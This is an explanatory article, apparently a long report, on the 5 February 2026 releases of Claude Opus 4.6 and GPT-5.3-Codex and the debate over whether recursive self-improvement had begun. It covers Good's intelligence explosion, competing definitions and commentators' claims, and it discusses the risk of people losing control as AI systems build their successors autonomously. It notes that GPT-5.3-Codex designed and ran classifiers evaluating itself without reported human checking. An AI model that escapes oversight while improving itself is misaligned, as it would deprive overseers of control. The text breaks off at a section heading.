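# The 5 February 2026 release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and the claim that recursive self-improvement had begun

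## The two releases and the meaning of recursive self-improvement

On 5 February 2026, the American artificial intelligence (AI) companies Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, respectively, within an hour of each other. Both are language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can use this ability to answer questions, hold a conversation or write software. Their ability to write software mattered most that week, because writing software is a large part of building an AI model. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, "We build Claude with Claude." In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), OpenAI described the model as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself".

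Some commentators thought the releases were very significant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote "Welcome to recursive self-improvement" in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *An AI Breakthrough that Will Go Down in History*, wrote in The Free Press on 8 February that the previous week had brought "a day that will go down in history".

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that AI able to build itself could bring enormous good in science and healthcare, but might also raise the risk of people losing control over AI systems. Whether this process began in February depends partly on what the two models did and partly on what the phrase means, since people use it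 in at least three ways.

### What each company released

Opus 4.6 was a general upgrade to what Anthropic called its "smartest model". The company released it on claude.ai, its public website, on all the major cloud platforms, and through its API, which lets other firms' programs send requests to the model. The API price stayed at $5 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent and $25 per million received. Anthropic advertised better coding and longer unsupervised work, but also financial analysis, documents, spreadsheets and presentations.

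Claude Opus 4.6 also offered a context window of a million tokens in beta, the first on an Opus model. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. In HellsMaddy's Hacker News thread, *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), one early user counted about 733,000 tokens in the first four Harry Potter novels, which fit, and about 1.75 million in all seven, which did not.

OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as bringing together the strengths of two earlier models, GPT-5.2-Codex in coding and GPT-5.2 in reasoning and professional work, and as running 25% faster. Its release was narrower than that of Opus 4.6. Only people with a paid ChatGPT plan could use it, and only inside Codex, OpenAI's product for programmers, which came as a desktop app, a command-line program, an extension for code editors and a website. OpenAI said API access would follow "soon". An outside researcher who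 wanted to check the companies' statements could therefore connect Opus 4.6 to their own testing software from the first day, but could use GPT-5.3-Codex only inside OpenAI's software.

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it carry out tasks, programmers put it in a harness, also called a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. Suppose someone asks the model to fix a broken export button. The harness passes the request to the model with a list of the commands it may use. The model writes a command to open a file, and the harness runs the command and returns the file's contents. The model then writes a change and a command to run the tests. If the tests fail, the harness returns the error message and the model tries again. A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes, runs and tests code in this way, over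 many steps towards a goal.

Anthropic's coding agent is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. Part of what Anthropic released on 5 February was a change to the harness, the software around the model. Claude Code could now run several agents side by side as a team, for instance to review a large body of code. So when an agent gets better at its job, the improvement may come from the model or from the harness. OpenAI's naming is also ambiguous, because "Codex" is both the name of the product and part of the name of the model. A sentence about Codex speeding up its own development could refer to the new model, early versions of it, or the product running an older model.

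Each company also published a system card, which reports a model's capability and safety tests at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, but concludes that it did not reach High on AI self-improvement. High is one of the capability levels at which OpenAI's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

### Which came first, and by how much

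Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 first. Tech Brew's *A heated rivalry* (2026), a day-by-day account of the week, says GPT-5.3-Codex followed "less than an hour" later. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* instead calls the launches "synchronized".

Timestamps on Hacker News, a forum where programmers share and discuss links, suggest that the two announcements came at most about half an hour apart. A user called HellsMaddy posted the link to Anthropic's announcement at 9:38 a.m. California time (5:38 p.m. UTC), and people were already commenting in the *GPT-5.3-Codex* thread at 10:10. One early commenter there remembered when AI labs avoided announcing things on the same day, and complained that they now did so "within 30 minutes".

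The gap may have been smaller. According to ForkLog, an online news outlet, the two companies had planned to launch at the same time, and Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. If OpenAI kept to the plan, the gap was 15 minutes. This doesn't fit the forum's timestamps perfectly. A planned start at 10 a.m. would put Anthropic's launch at 9:45, seven minutes after HellsMaddy's link, though the link may have gone up before the announcement. Within minutes, commenters on Hacker News guessed at motives. One thought Anthropic had hurried to launch before 10 a.m. to avoid having to publish a comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex. Others suspected OpenAI of waiting for its rival. The evidence for the schedule change is ForkLog's report. The best estimate is a gap of 15 to 30 minutes, with Anthropic first.

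The rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI was unusually public that week. On Wednesday, 4 February, Anthropic published four commercials, two of them for Sunday's Super Bowl, that mocked advertising in chatbot conversations, which OpenAI had just begun to test. Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling them "clearly dishonest". OpenAI used its own Super Bowl slot to advertise Codex, according to Goldman's Fortune article *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash signals we've entered AI's trash talk era* (2026).

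This gives the shared release date a fairly ordinary explanation. Two competitors selling to the same programmers will watch each other's release schedules, and Riley (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* that they released models on the same day again on 22 September. Evidence that AI research had sped up has to come from how the companies built the models, not from the timing of the launches.

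### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, set out the idea behind the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

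Good's argument starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything. Nobody had such a machine on 5 February 2026, and the argument does not cover a machine that is excellent at fixing code but poor at deciding what research to do.

Good also moves quickly from "better" to "explosion". Each machine in a series can improve on the last without an explosion if the improvements shrink. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the gains run 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. An explosion requires each machine's gain in design ability to make up for the next improvement being harder to find. Good took this for granted, and much of the present disagreement is about whether it's true.

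### Three senses of the phrase

In its weakest sense, recursive self-improvement means AI-assisted development, in which people build a new model and use existing AI tools for part of the work. In one example from Anthropic, a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little background. Claude went through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, and in about two hours found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimated that this would normally have taken two to three days. A person had set Claude's goal, and people ran the project of building the new model throughout.

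If the phrase means only this, it describes something real that began before 5 February. According to Anthropic's own timeline, its staff were using chatbots between 2023 and 2025 to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their editors by hand. Tech Brew pointed out that Anthropic had also made much the same boast weeks earlier about Cowork, its agent for office work. Other software firms also give AI the tasks that OpenAI listed for Codex (managing deployments, debugging, handling test results), which is why Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called the headline "Codex built itself" an overstatement.

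An accelerating loop is a stronger condition, in which each model speeds up work on the next by more than the last one did, while people remain in charge, choosing the experiments and judging the results. For example, a team might need twelve months to build a new model unaided, but ten with the help of its current model. The same amount of work would then take seven months with the help of the new model, and four with the one after that. If the work took ten months with each of these models, they would be useful tools, but there would be no accelerating loop.

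This sense of recursive self-improvement is hard to establish because it is a claim about a series of models. A single launch can show at most that one model helped with one project. Showing that the help is growing requires comparing the speed-up from one model with the speed-up from the next on the same kind of work.

In full recursive self-improvement, the strongest sense of the term, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. It would decide what sort of model to build, devise and run the experiments, write the code, and train and test the model. The successor would then do the same, though people might still watch. In the version Anthropic describes, most human effort moves to overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" run by AI systems, and the pace of progress depends on how much computing power those systems have and how quickly they find more efficient methods.

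Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the next. If an agent wrote every line of a company's code but people still chose every experiment, the company would be no closer to full recursive self-improvement in the respect that matters. A company could also have an accelerating loop for several years and then lose it because the remaining improvements became too hard to find or it ran short of chips.

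### Anthropic's definition of June 2026

Four months after the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic adopted the strongest sense of "recursive self-improvement". Favaro and Clark reserve the phrase for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They write "We are not there yet", and add that such a system is not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. They say the missing ability is judgement. Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remained well behind them at choosing which goals were worth pursuing.

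By June, Anthropic also had a newer and stronger model than Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic hadn't reached recursive self-improvement, as it understands the term, with that model, it hadn't done so in February either.

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development and the efficiency gains compound, while people continue to set directions and judge results. This is close to the accelerating loop, and Favaro and Clark think their evidence points to it. The third is full recursive self-improvement. Their wording here is inconsistent. They repeatedly use the word "full", which suggests there is also a partial kind, but the word adds nothing if recursive self-improvement already means a system that builds its successor alone.

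Readers used "recursive self-improvement" even more loosely. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, says the phrase "erupted on social media" after the essay came out. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, another term with many definitions.) The explainer describes the essay as tracking productivity gains among Anthropic's own software engineers. The essay therefore popularized the phrase with figures about engineers working with machines, although it reserves the phrase for machines working alone.

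An engineer may read "the new model helped build the next" as meaning that the model found some bugs. An investor may take it to mean that development is getting faster with each model and will continue to do so. Someone who has read Good may picture a machine designing its successor. All three readings are possible because "helped" covers any amount of help, from correcting a typing error to doing nearly the whole job. Altman's remark on launch day, which OODA Loop quotes, is just as ambiguous. Altman wrote that using 5.3-Codex had made it much faster to ship 5.3-Codex, and that this was "a sign of things to come". The first part describes AI-assisted development, but the "things to come" could be more of the same, an accelerating loop, or a machine that needs no engineers.

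## What Mowshowitz, Cowen and Ball claimed

Zvi Mowshowitz, Tyler Cowen and Dean Ball wrote about recursive self-improvement in the week after 5 February 2026, but each used the phrase to mean something different. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote first and was the most careful. Cowen and Mowshowitz later made bolder claims.

### Ball's essay of 5 February

Ball published *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, carried the opening on its website and dates the piece 5 February, the day of the releases. Ball mentions neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. He argues that America's leading AI companies have begun to automate large parts of their research and engineering. He expects each company's effective workforce to grow within a year or two from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands,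 nearly all of them AI agents.

Ball thought this would probably be the most important development in AI over the coming year, and that it was "unlikely to 'happen' in one recognizably discrete event". He wrote that it was in some sense already happening, and that almost all of it would take place where outsiders couldn't see it. He uses "recursive self-improvement" only in his title. The text is about automated AI research, which for now means only AI-assisted development.

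He asks readers to accept four assumptions:

- AI research and engineering consists largely of tasks such as making software more efficient, designing and testing experiments on how to train models, and building the interfaces through which people use them.
- A great deal of this work comes down to software engineering.
- AI models are not yet geniuses, but they are reaching quite high levels of human competence.
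- The companies are serious about automating research soon, and their staff are telling the truth when they say that AI already writes a large fraction of their code.

Ball concludes from these assumptions that automated AI research "of some form or another" will happen soon. The conclusion is modest, and they nearly support it. Its weakest support is the companies' honesty, which outsiders have to take on trust. Describing AI research as mostly software engineering also leaves out some of the work. Ball himself writes that models "often fall down altogether" when it comes to interesting hypotheses and research agendas. And if computing power is scarce, someone must still decide whose experiments get it, which Ball describes as a matter of office politics and much harder to automate than coding.

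Ball answers that the models may not need good ideas of their own. A brilliant researcher with many automated juniors could test far more ideas. He imagines a company with 1,000 technical staff, 800 of them looking for small gains within current methods and 200 exploring new ones. Automation would let the 800 search much more widely, though they might find only what people would have found anyway. It would also let the 200 try new directions much faster. People still choose the directions in this example, so it is at most an accelerating loop.

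Ball doesn't commit to an estimate of how much faster progress would become. He describes two scenarios using the analogy of a Bugatti, a very fast sports car. In the first, which he calls the bearish one, a bystander sees one Bugatti drive past at 200 miles per hour and another, a few minutes later, at 300. The difference is huge to anyone inside the car, but both look extremely fast to the bystander. AI research may likewise speed up dramatically while most of the public notices nothing and pundits conclude that the talk of automation was hype. In the other scenario, the second Bugatti has taught itself to fly. The people at the wheel can explain how the car did it, but they didn't do the work. Automation has then changed what kind of thing AI is, and the change is obvious to everyone.

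This makes it hard to name the day on which recursive self-improvement began. If the bearish scenario is right, a real acceleration could happen without any day feeling historic. Bystanders can't measure the speed of progress, so a day could also feel historic to them when nothing had accelerated.

### Ball's proposal for outside checks

Ball turned to policy in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, which FAI dates 12 February. He now quoted OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex helping with its own development as a sign that automation had begun "to some extent". His bearish case was a jump in the pace of progress like the one that followed the first reasoning models. His most bullish case was an intelligence explosion, with something like superintelligence arriving a few months to a couple of years after automated research begins "in earnest". He thought an outcome between the two was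 most likely, and considered the uncertainty the most important fact for policymakers.

A reader from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, asked people not to take "in earnest" to mean "now". The reader's colleagues expected an intelligence explosion only around the time of full automation, which was probably still some years away. They estimated that existing AI systems gave an overall speed-up of less than 50%.

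Ball's proposal starts from two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require large AI developers to document how they assess and address catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Neither provides a way to check that a company follows its own plan. Ball compares this to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts without having anyone audit them. He wants private expert organisations, overseen by federal agencies, to verify that AI companies follow their safety policies. The same organisations could report to the government on what automated AI research means for jobs, competition and national security.

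This wouldn't necessarily need a new law. An insurer could cover some of an AI company's legal liability if the company passed the checks. Ball opposed having the government write technical standards at this stage because he doubted officials could design good ones.

Ball saw the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex as an example of the problem. Within 24 hours, The Midas Project, an AI safety organisation, alleged on X that OpenAI had broken SB 53 and could owe millions in fines. Ball declined to say who was right because he was advising an organisation writing a report on the law. He thought it was bad, whoever was right, that people had to settle the matter by arguing on the internet.

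Ball says his idea could fail if the checks cost so much that new companies couldn't enter the field, if the industry captured the organisations meant to check it, or if the process turned into box-ticking. He also discloses a small equity stake in an AI insurance start-up, a kind of business that would gain if insurers began to demand verification.

Another weakness is that Ball's verifiers might reveal little about recursive self-improvement. They would first check safety promises, and a company could keep them all without the public learning how much faster its research was going. In March, Shakeel Hashim wrote in *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer, that policymakers should demand data on how far the companies had automated their own research.

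### Cowen's case for a historic day

Cowen claimed that a single day mattered, which Ball had avoided claiming. In his column of 8 February, he says the two models are so important because AI rather than people did "much of the programming work behind them". As an example, he cites Anthropic insiders' claim that Claude writes effectively all the code behind the company's products, though he grants that people can debate how much human guidance goes into it. He also discloses that he sits on the Anthropic Economic Advisory Council. His example therefore comes from staff at a company he advises, though this is no reason to dismiss the column.

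Cowen put a longer extract on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *Recursive self-improvement from AI models*. He attributes the phrase to "people in the AI world" and predicts that releases will come more and more often, because after another one or two versions "the model will probably be able to update itself more rapidly yet". He writes that the pace will be limited because "for the foreseeable future, the AIs require human guidance and assistance in improving themselves". He adds that lawyers must approve each release, someone must plan the marketing, and safety testing, energy and computing power all impose delays or costs.

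Cowen describes AI-assisted development today and predicts an accelerating loop. His remark about human guidance rules out full recursive self-improvement for now, despite his phrase "update itself". AI-assisted development need not lead to an accelerating loop. If AI wrote all the code for two successive models, its share of the programming would be the same both times, and the time it saved might be the same too. An accelerating loop requires the second saving to be larger.

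Cowen also writes that the 5 February releases "revealed" where AI was heading. If he means the word literally, observers like him saw something that day that had already been going on for some time. The date could still go down in history, as the date of a discovery might, even if nothing changed inside either company that day.

Some of what excites Cowen doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, because good coding agents could bring it about even if AI research never sped up. He expects small teams to take over much of the work of major software companies. He also expects chip design and drone software to improve faster, with effects reaching as far as film-making.

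### Mowshowitz's greeting

In the opening lines of his Opus 4.6 review, Mowshowitz notes that a substantial upgrade had arrived two months after Opus 4.5, then writes "Welcome to recursive self-improvement." He says that people used to call this pace remarkably fast, and that it is probably the new normal until things get faster still. At the end, he writes that "AI is increasingly accelerating the development of AI."

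His evidence for this is the short gap between releases. In the closing section he says less than two months passed between the two Opus models, but the gap was 73 days, from 24 November to 5 February. OpenAI had been quicker, with 49 days between its last two Codex models. But a company can shorten the gap by releasing smaller improvements, so a short gap can't establish the loop by itself.

Mowshowitz thought Cowen had not followed his own reasoning through. He argued that if the gap between models keeps shrinking, the gaps add up to a finite time, which "suggests a singularity in 2027", meaning a point at which AI improves faster than anyone can follow. If the next gap is two months and each later gap is a fixed fraction *r* of the one before, the gaps total 2/(1 − *r*) months. If each gap is half the previous one, infinitely many models arrive within four months, by early June 2026. If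 each is 85% of the previous one, they arrive within a little over 13 months, by about March 2027.

So the date depends heavily on *r*, and nobody could have estimated *r* from the one or two gaps available in February. Cowen's scenario also differs from the one Mowshowitz attributes to him. Cowen imagines the gap falling to a month and staying there for the rest of the year, and an infinite series of one-month gaps does not add up to a finite time.

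Mowshowitz makes a better objection to Cowen's list of delays when he asks why a wait before public release would matter if the company is already using the model to produce the next one. This is a good reply to the points about lawyers and marketing plans, but not to those about shortages of computing power or the need for human guidance, which also slow work inside the company. Mowshowitz answers that sufficiently advanced AI would remove the human bottlenecks too. That may be true, but such an AI would be close to full recursive self-improvement, and he had offered evidence only for something much weaker.

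He used the greeting again as the title of that week's news round-up, where he credited Ball with pointing out that recursive self-improvement "is here and it is happening". Ball had been more guarded, writing that the automation of AI research was already happening "in some important sense". In the same round-up, Mowshowitz called the current period a "slow" takeoff, meaning that the central events take months or years, and thought it would probably turn gradually into a fast one. A few days earlier, in the first of two posts on the system card for Opus 4.6, he had written that "we are very much not ready for recursive self-improvement".

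These statements can all be true, even though they look contradictory. An accelerating loop in its early stages would look like a slow takeoff, and people can be unready for something that has already started. The statements would conflict only if he meant that full recursive self-improvement had arrived, and he didn't think it had. He complained that AI was improving faster than companies could test it for safety. In his second post on the system card, he judged that Anthropic had been right to release Opus 4.6, but that its process was "breaking down" and couldn't be relied on for Opus 5. He was worried mainly about future models. Separate terms for a quick upgrade and an infinite series of models would have been clearer.

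He later drew the distinction himself on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In *Zvi's Mic Works!*, the host, Nathan Labenz, summarises Mowshowitz's view as that recent events have taken AI from the beginning of its story to the middle, and that the end-game will start when AI systems drive progress so much that human research talent no longer matters.

### Threshold, change of speed, or discovery

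People who call a date a turning point may mean that AI became able to do something it couldn't do before, that progress changed speed, or that many people noticed a change that had already happened.

The evidence for a threshold on 5 February is mixed, and some of the evidence against it comes from Mowshowitz. He calls Opus 4.5, the November model, "the threshold moment for Claude Code", and says it doesn't look as if Opus 4.6 allows another step change "quite yet". The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index, on which Opus 4.6 scored 156 and Opus 4.5 scored 152. OpenAI's model of 11 December scored 157, so on this measure Opus 4.6 was not the strongest model available on the day it came out.

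But an overall score can hide a jump on one kind of task. The best example is a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic set 16 Opus 4.6 agents to write one from scratch. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in API costs, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. Opus 4.5 could write a working compiler, but not one that could compile any large real project.

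Carlini's result marks a real but rather specialised threshold. Mowshowitz points out that the plan needed a reliable way to tell whether the compiler worked. Someone deciding which AI research to pursue has no such test. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, asked how much human effort had gone into the compiler's tests, and another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, called the project "very cherry-picked" among software projects.

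Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, compared the two new models in Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026). The "fine margins" he saw between them don't rule out a turning point, since the two could both be far ahead of earlier models. His remark that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had already brought a "step change in performance" is more relevant to that question. He thought GPT-5.3-Codex had improved on its predecessors much more than Opus 4.6 had. Earlier versions of Codex had regularly failed at basic jobs such as creating a new branch, a separate line of work on the same code. If 5 February was a threshold for ordinary programmers, it was mainly one for users of OpenAI's tools.

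A single launch can't show that the pace of research has changed. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's staff had been using Opus 4.6 for some time before its public release. If the model sped up Anthropic's research, the speed-up began before the release date, when staff started using it, and nobody outside the company recorded that day.

### November 2025 and other dates

Several programmers date the big change in coding agents to November 2025. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, said in a September talk, *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, that for him the year had begun two months early, with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Each was an incremental improvement on the model before it, but with them coding agents went from often making mistakes to being "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis". Willison thinks that every now and then a small improvement in a model is enough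 to make something work that didn't really work before.

The software engineer Martin Fowler, in *November Inflection* (2026), agrees about the month and adds that the Christmas break gave busy people time to try the new models. Fowler names GPT-5.2 as OpenAI's November model, although it came out in December. Willison made the same mistake in January, but his later posts name GPT-5.1.

On this account, the models became good enough in November, programmers found out in December, and they started using the tools at work in January. Cowen's column appeared in February. This timing fits the idea that 5 February was when people, or at least those who don't program for a living, discovered how good the models had become.

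In November 2026 Willison reviewed the year in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. The first inflection point is November 2025. The second is June and July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 became available. Willison found that such a model could solve a problem by brute force if he gave it a goal and the right tools. He gave a later version access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and it located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres. The third is September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and at designing games that were fun. Willison told Claude Opus 5.5 to make a dull strategy game "a LOT more fun", and the model spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing it.

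February isn't on the list. Willison had also proposed April 2026, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, as when better coding agents began to show up in the AI companies' revenue. He was still undecided about whether Claude Fable 5.2, his favourite model at the time, deserved a place of its own.

So many inflection points have been declared that the term is starting to lose its use. In *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture*, O'Shei (2026) replied to Willison that a real one should change how engineers design software or what it costs to run. For instance, a model might become dependable enough that engineers can remove the safeguards they had built around it. He suggests looking at "which failures quietly stopped happening". Willison's November date fits this standard well, since he previously had to correct Claude Code so often that it hardly saved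 him time. Opus 4.6 meets the standard less clearly, as Alon Torres, a user whom Mowshowitz quotes, could give it a wider range of tasks than before but found that the need to check its work "hasn't really improved".

November is the better supported date for when coding agents became useful. But all these dates concern what programmers could do with a model they had bought, and none is direct evidence of how fast Anthropic or OpenAI was developing the next one.

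### How the phrase spread

In the same week as Mowshowitz's review, Matt Shumer, a San Francisco developer, published an essay that caused alarm and went viral in the tech industry. Shumer argued that the latest models were effectively a second generation of AI, and that everything had changed in the months since the previous autumn. In Mowshowitz's summary, the essay told a general audience that AI was now in a "soft" kind of recursive self-improvement.

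In March, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told TIME magazine that recursive self-improvement, "in the broadest sense, is not a future phenomenon" but a present one. The broadest sense includes any AI-assisted development. Transformer quoted Hubinger a few lines after defining recursive self-improvement as AI "autonomously building new and improved versions of itself", which is roughly the narrowest sense, so a hurried reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic's models were already building their successors alone. The same article reports that Cotra, who had recently joined METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2026.

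By May the abbreviation "RSI" was familiar enough that Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's Jack Clark, used it in a headline without explanation. Clark then co-wrote the company's June essay, and the phrase spread far beyond specialist newsletters. According to the explainer *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI announced that it too saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI launched a research group called the RSI Lab. The explainer argued that true recursive self-improvement was still distant.

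Others thought the claim was too strong. Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA, expected recursive self-improvement to take longer to reach than Anthropic did. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and computing power. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought the June essay contained some marketing, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

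The AI researcher Jeremy Howard had a different complaint, which Willison reposted on 10 June. Howard argued that if Anthropic believed the world should slow down, it should stop its own staff from using its best model for AI research. Howard himself didn't want a slowdown and preferred to make the technology open to everyone.

By then the phrase had moved far from its earlier technical meaning. In a post excerpted on Feedbagel, the AI researcher Lilian Weng traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it in 2008 for an AI that uses its intelligence to improve the machinery that produces that intelligence. Willison now defines it on his blog as "when AI systems help train their successors", which would cover an agent that fixes a bug in the training software. Investors had also taken an interest, and in June the technology analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest very large seed rounds,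 the first money that investors put into a company, had gone to start-ups working on recursive self-improvement.

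## How the models were used in making themselves

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread easily in 2026 partly because OpenAI had described what sounded like an example. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex "instrumental in creating itself" and then listed the jobs its staff gave to Codex. Many of these are routine at any software company, and only the work on the training run could have directly made the model more capable.

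A language model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts to make the model better at its tasks. The weights stay fixed after training, though engineers can still make the model faster, cheaper or more useful by changing the harness or the computers that run it.

### The jobs OpenAI gave to Codex

OpenAI names a team or a person behind nearly every job.

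| What Codex did | Who asked for it | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored and debugged the training run | Research team | The model's abilities, or only how soon training finished |
| Tracked patterns during training, analysed the quality of interactions and proposed fixes | Research team | The model's abilities, if researchers adopted a fix |
| Built applications that compare the new model's behaviour with that of older models | Research team | What researchers knew about the model |
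| Optimised and adapted the harness | Engineering team | Operation |
| Found context-rendering bugs and the cause of low cache hit rates | Engineering team | Operation |
| Scaled clusters of chips during the launch | Not stated | Operation |
| Wrote text classifiers and ran them over session logs | One researcher | What OpenAI knew about the model |
| Built data pipelines and charts | One data scientist | What OpenAI knew about the model |

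A training run uses many chips for a long time, and someone has to notice faults and find their causes. How much Codex's help matters depends on the fault. If Codex found a broken machine that had stopped the run, the model would be the same but finished sooner. If the grading software was marking correct answers as wrong, the model was learning the wrong thing, and a fix would make it more capable. OpenAI gives no example of either kind, so outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-5.3-Codex's ability came from Codex's fixes.

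The low cache hit rates waste time and money but don't make the model less capable. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains that the harness sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on, for a total of about 5 million over 100 steps. A cache keeps the work already done on the earlier text, so the model processes only the new tokens each time, or 100,000 in all. But the cache works only if the earlier text is exactly the same, so even a bug that made Codex list the available tools in an inconsistent order once caused misses.

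A context-rendering bug is presumably a fault in how the harness lays out the text the model receives. If the harness cut off the end of an error message, for example, the model might repair the wrong thing. Fixing the harness would then improve the agent's results without changing the model's weights.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, told LinearB that the team fixes some problems in the harness and others by training a new model. So the claim that "Codex improved Codex" can be true of the agent even if it is false of the model.

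Scaling clusters means giving the model more chips when many people are using it and fewer when they aren't. Cloud companies have long had software that does this automatically. The model was already finished by launch, so this job can't have helped to create it.

During alpha testing, before the release, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model got done per turn. GPT-5.3-Codex chose to answer this by writing several simple regex classifiers, programs that search text for set patterns. They estimated how often the model asked for clarification, how users reacted and how far each task had progressed. The model ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report. This method is rough, because a pattern that counts "thanks" as a good reaction would also count "thanks, but it's still broken".

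OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that users were happier and that the agent made more progress with fewer questions. The model had designed and run this test of itself and reported the results. They may well be right, but OpenAI doesn't mention anyone checking the classifiers against logs that a person had read.

The data scientist had a related problem. The trial produced strange results because the new model differed so much from its predecessors. GPT-5.3-Codex helped to build new pipelines (software that collects and prepares data) and summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes. This is the only measure of speed on the list, and OpenAI doesn't say how long a person would have taken.

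The announcement credits GPT-5.3-Codex by name with work on the classifiers and pipelines and with scaling the clusters, all done once there was a model to test or launch. For the training run and the harness, it says only "Codex", which doesn't identify the model, although the summary near the top credits "early versions" of the new model with debugging the training. The team may have switched models during the work.

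### How an early version can help a later one

Early versions of a model exist because developers save copies of its weights during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 calls these copies "snapshots". A snapshot runs like a finished model. Suppose a company saves one in the third week of training and connects it to a harness, and a researcher asks it why scores on one kind of task have stopped rising. It reads the logs, finds a broken test that rejects good answers, and writes a correction, which the researcher accepts. Training continues, and the model is better by week six because of the correction, though the snapshot from week three is unchanged.

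"Itself" in OpenAI's sentence therefore refers to a series of versions with the same name. OpenAI doesn't claim that any version edited its own weights. A model couldn't easily do that the way a programmer edits code, because nobody understands most of the weights well enough to know which numbers to change to improve planning, for example. A coding agent can change the software and data used in training, but the model improves only after more training, which takes time and chips.

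AI judgement also affected Opus 4.6's weights more directly, through reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which Anthropic lists among its training methods. A model rates answers, and training makes the kinds of answer it rated highly more likely. This shapes a model more than finding a cache bug does, but Anthropic described the method in 2022, and people set it up and decide what the ratings should reward.

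OpenAI gives much of the credit for GPT-5.3-Codex to earlier research, writing that the recent gains "build on the fruit of research projects spanning months or years" across the company. The new model can have helped only with the last part of any project that began years ago. OpenAI adds that Codex is now accelerating these projects, and that many of its researchers and engineers say their job is fundamentally different from what it was two months earlier. It describes the overall effect as "powerful acceleration", but does not estimate the hours saved or compare the model's help with that of earlier models.

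Karel D'Oosterlinck, a researcher at OpenAI, described such help in more detail in a post that Willison quoted on 6 February, about spending $10,000 to automate research with Codex. For a quick experiment in an unfamiliar part of the code, Codex searches the company's Slack channels, reads the related discussions and picks out useful changes from colleagues' experimental code. It writes notes on these with links, then sets up the experiment. It also chooses many of the hyperparameters, which are settings that people normally fix before training, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. D'Oosterlinck says that choosing them without Codex would take much more effort.

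This is closer to research than most of what OpenAI's announcement describes, because a hyperparameter can affect how well a model learns. D'Oosterlinck still decided which experiment to run.

### Claude's part in Opus 4.6

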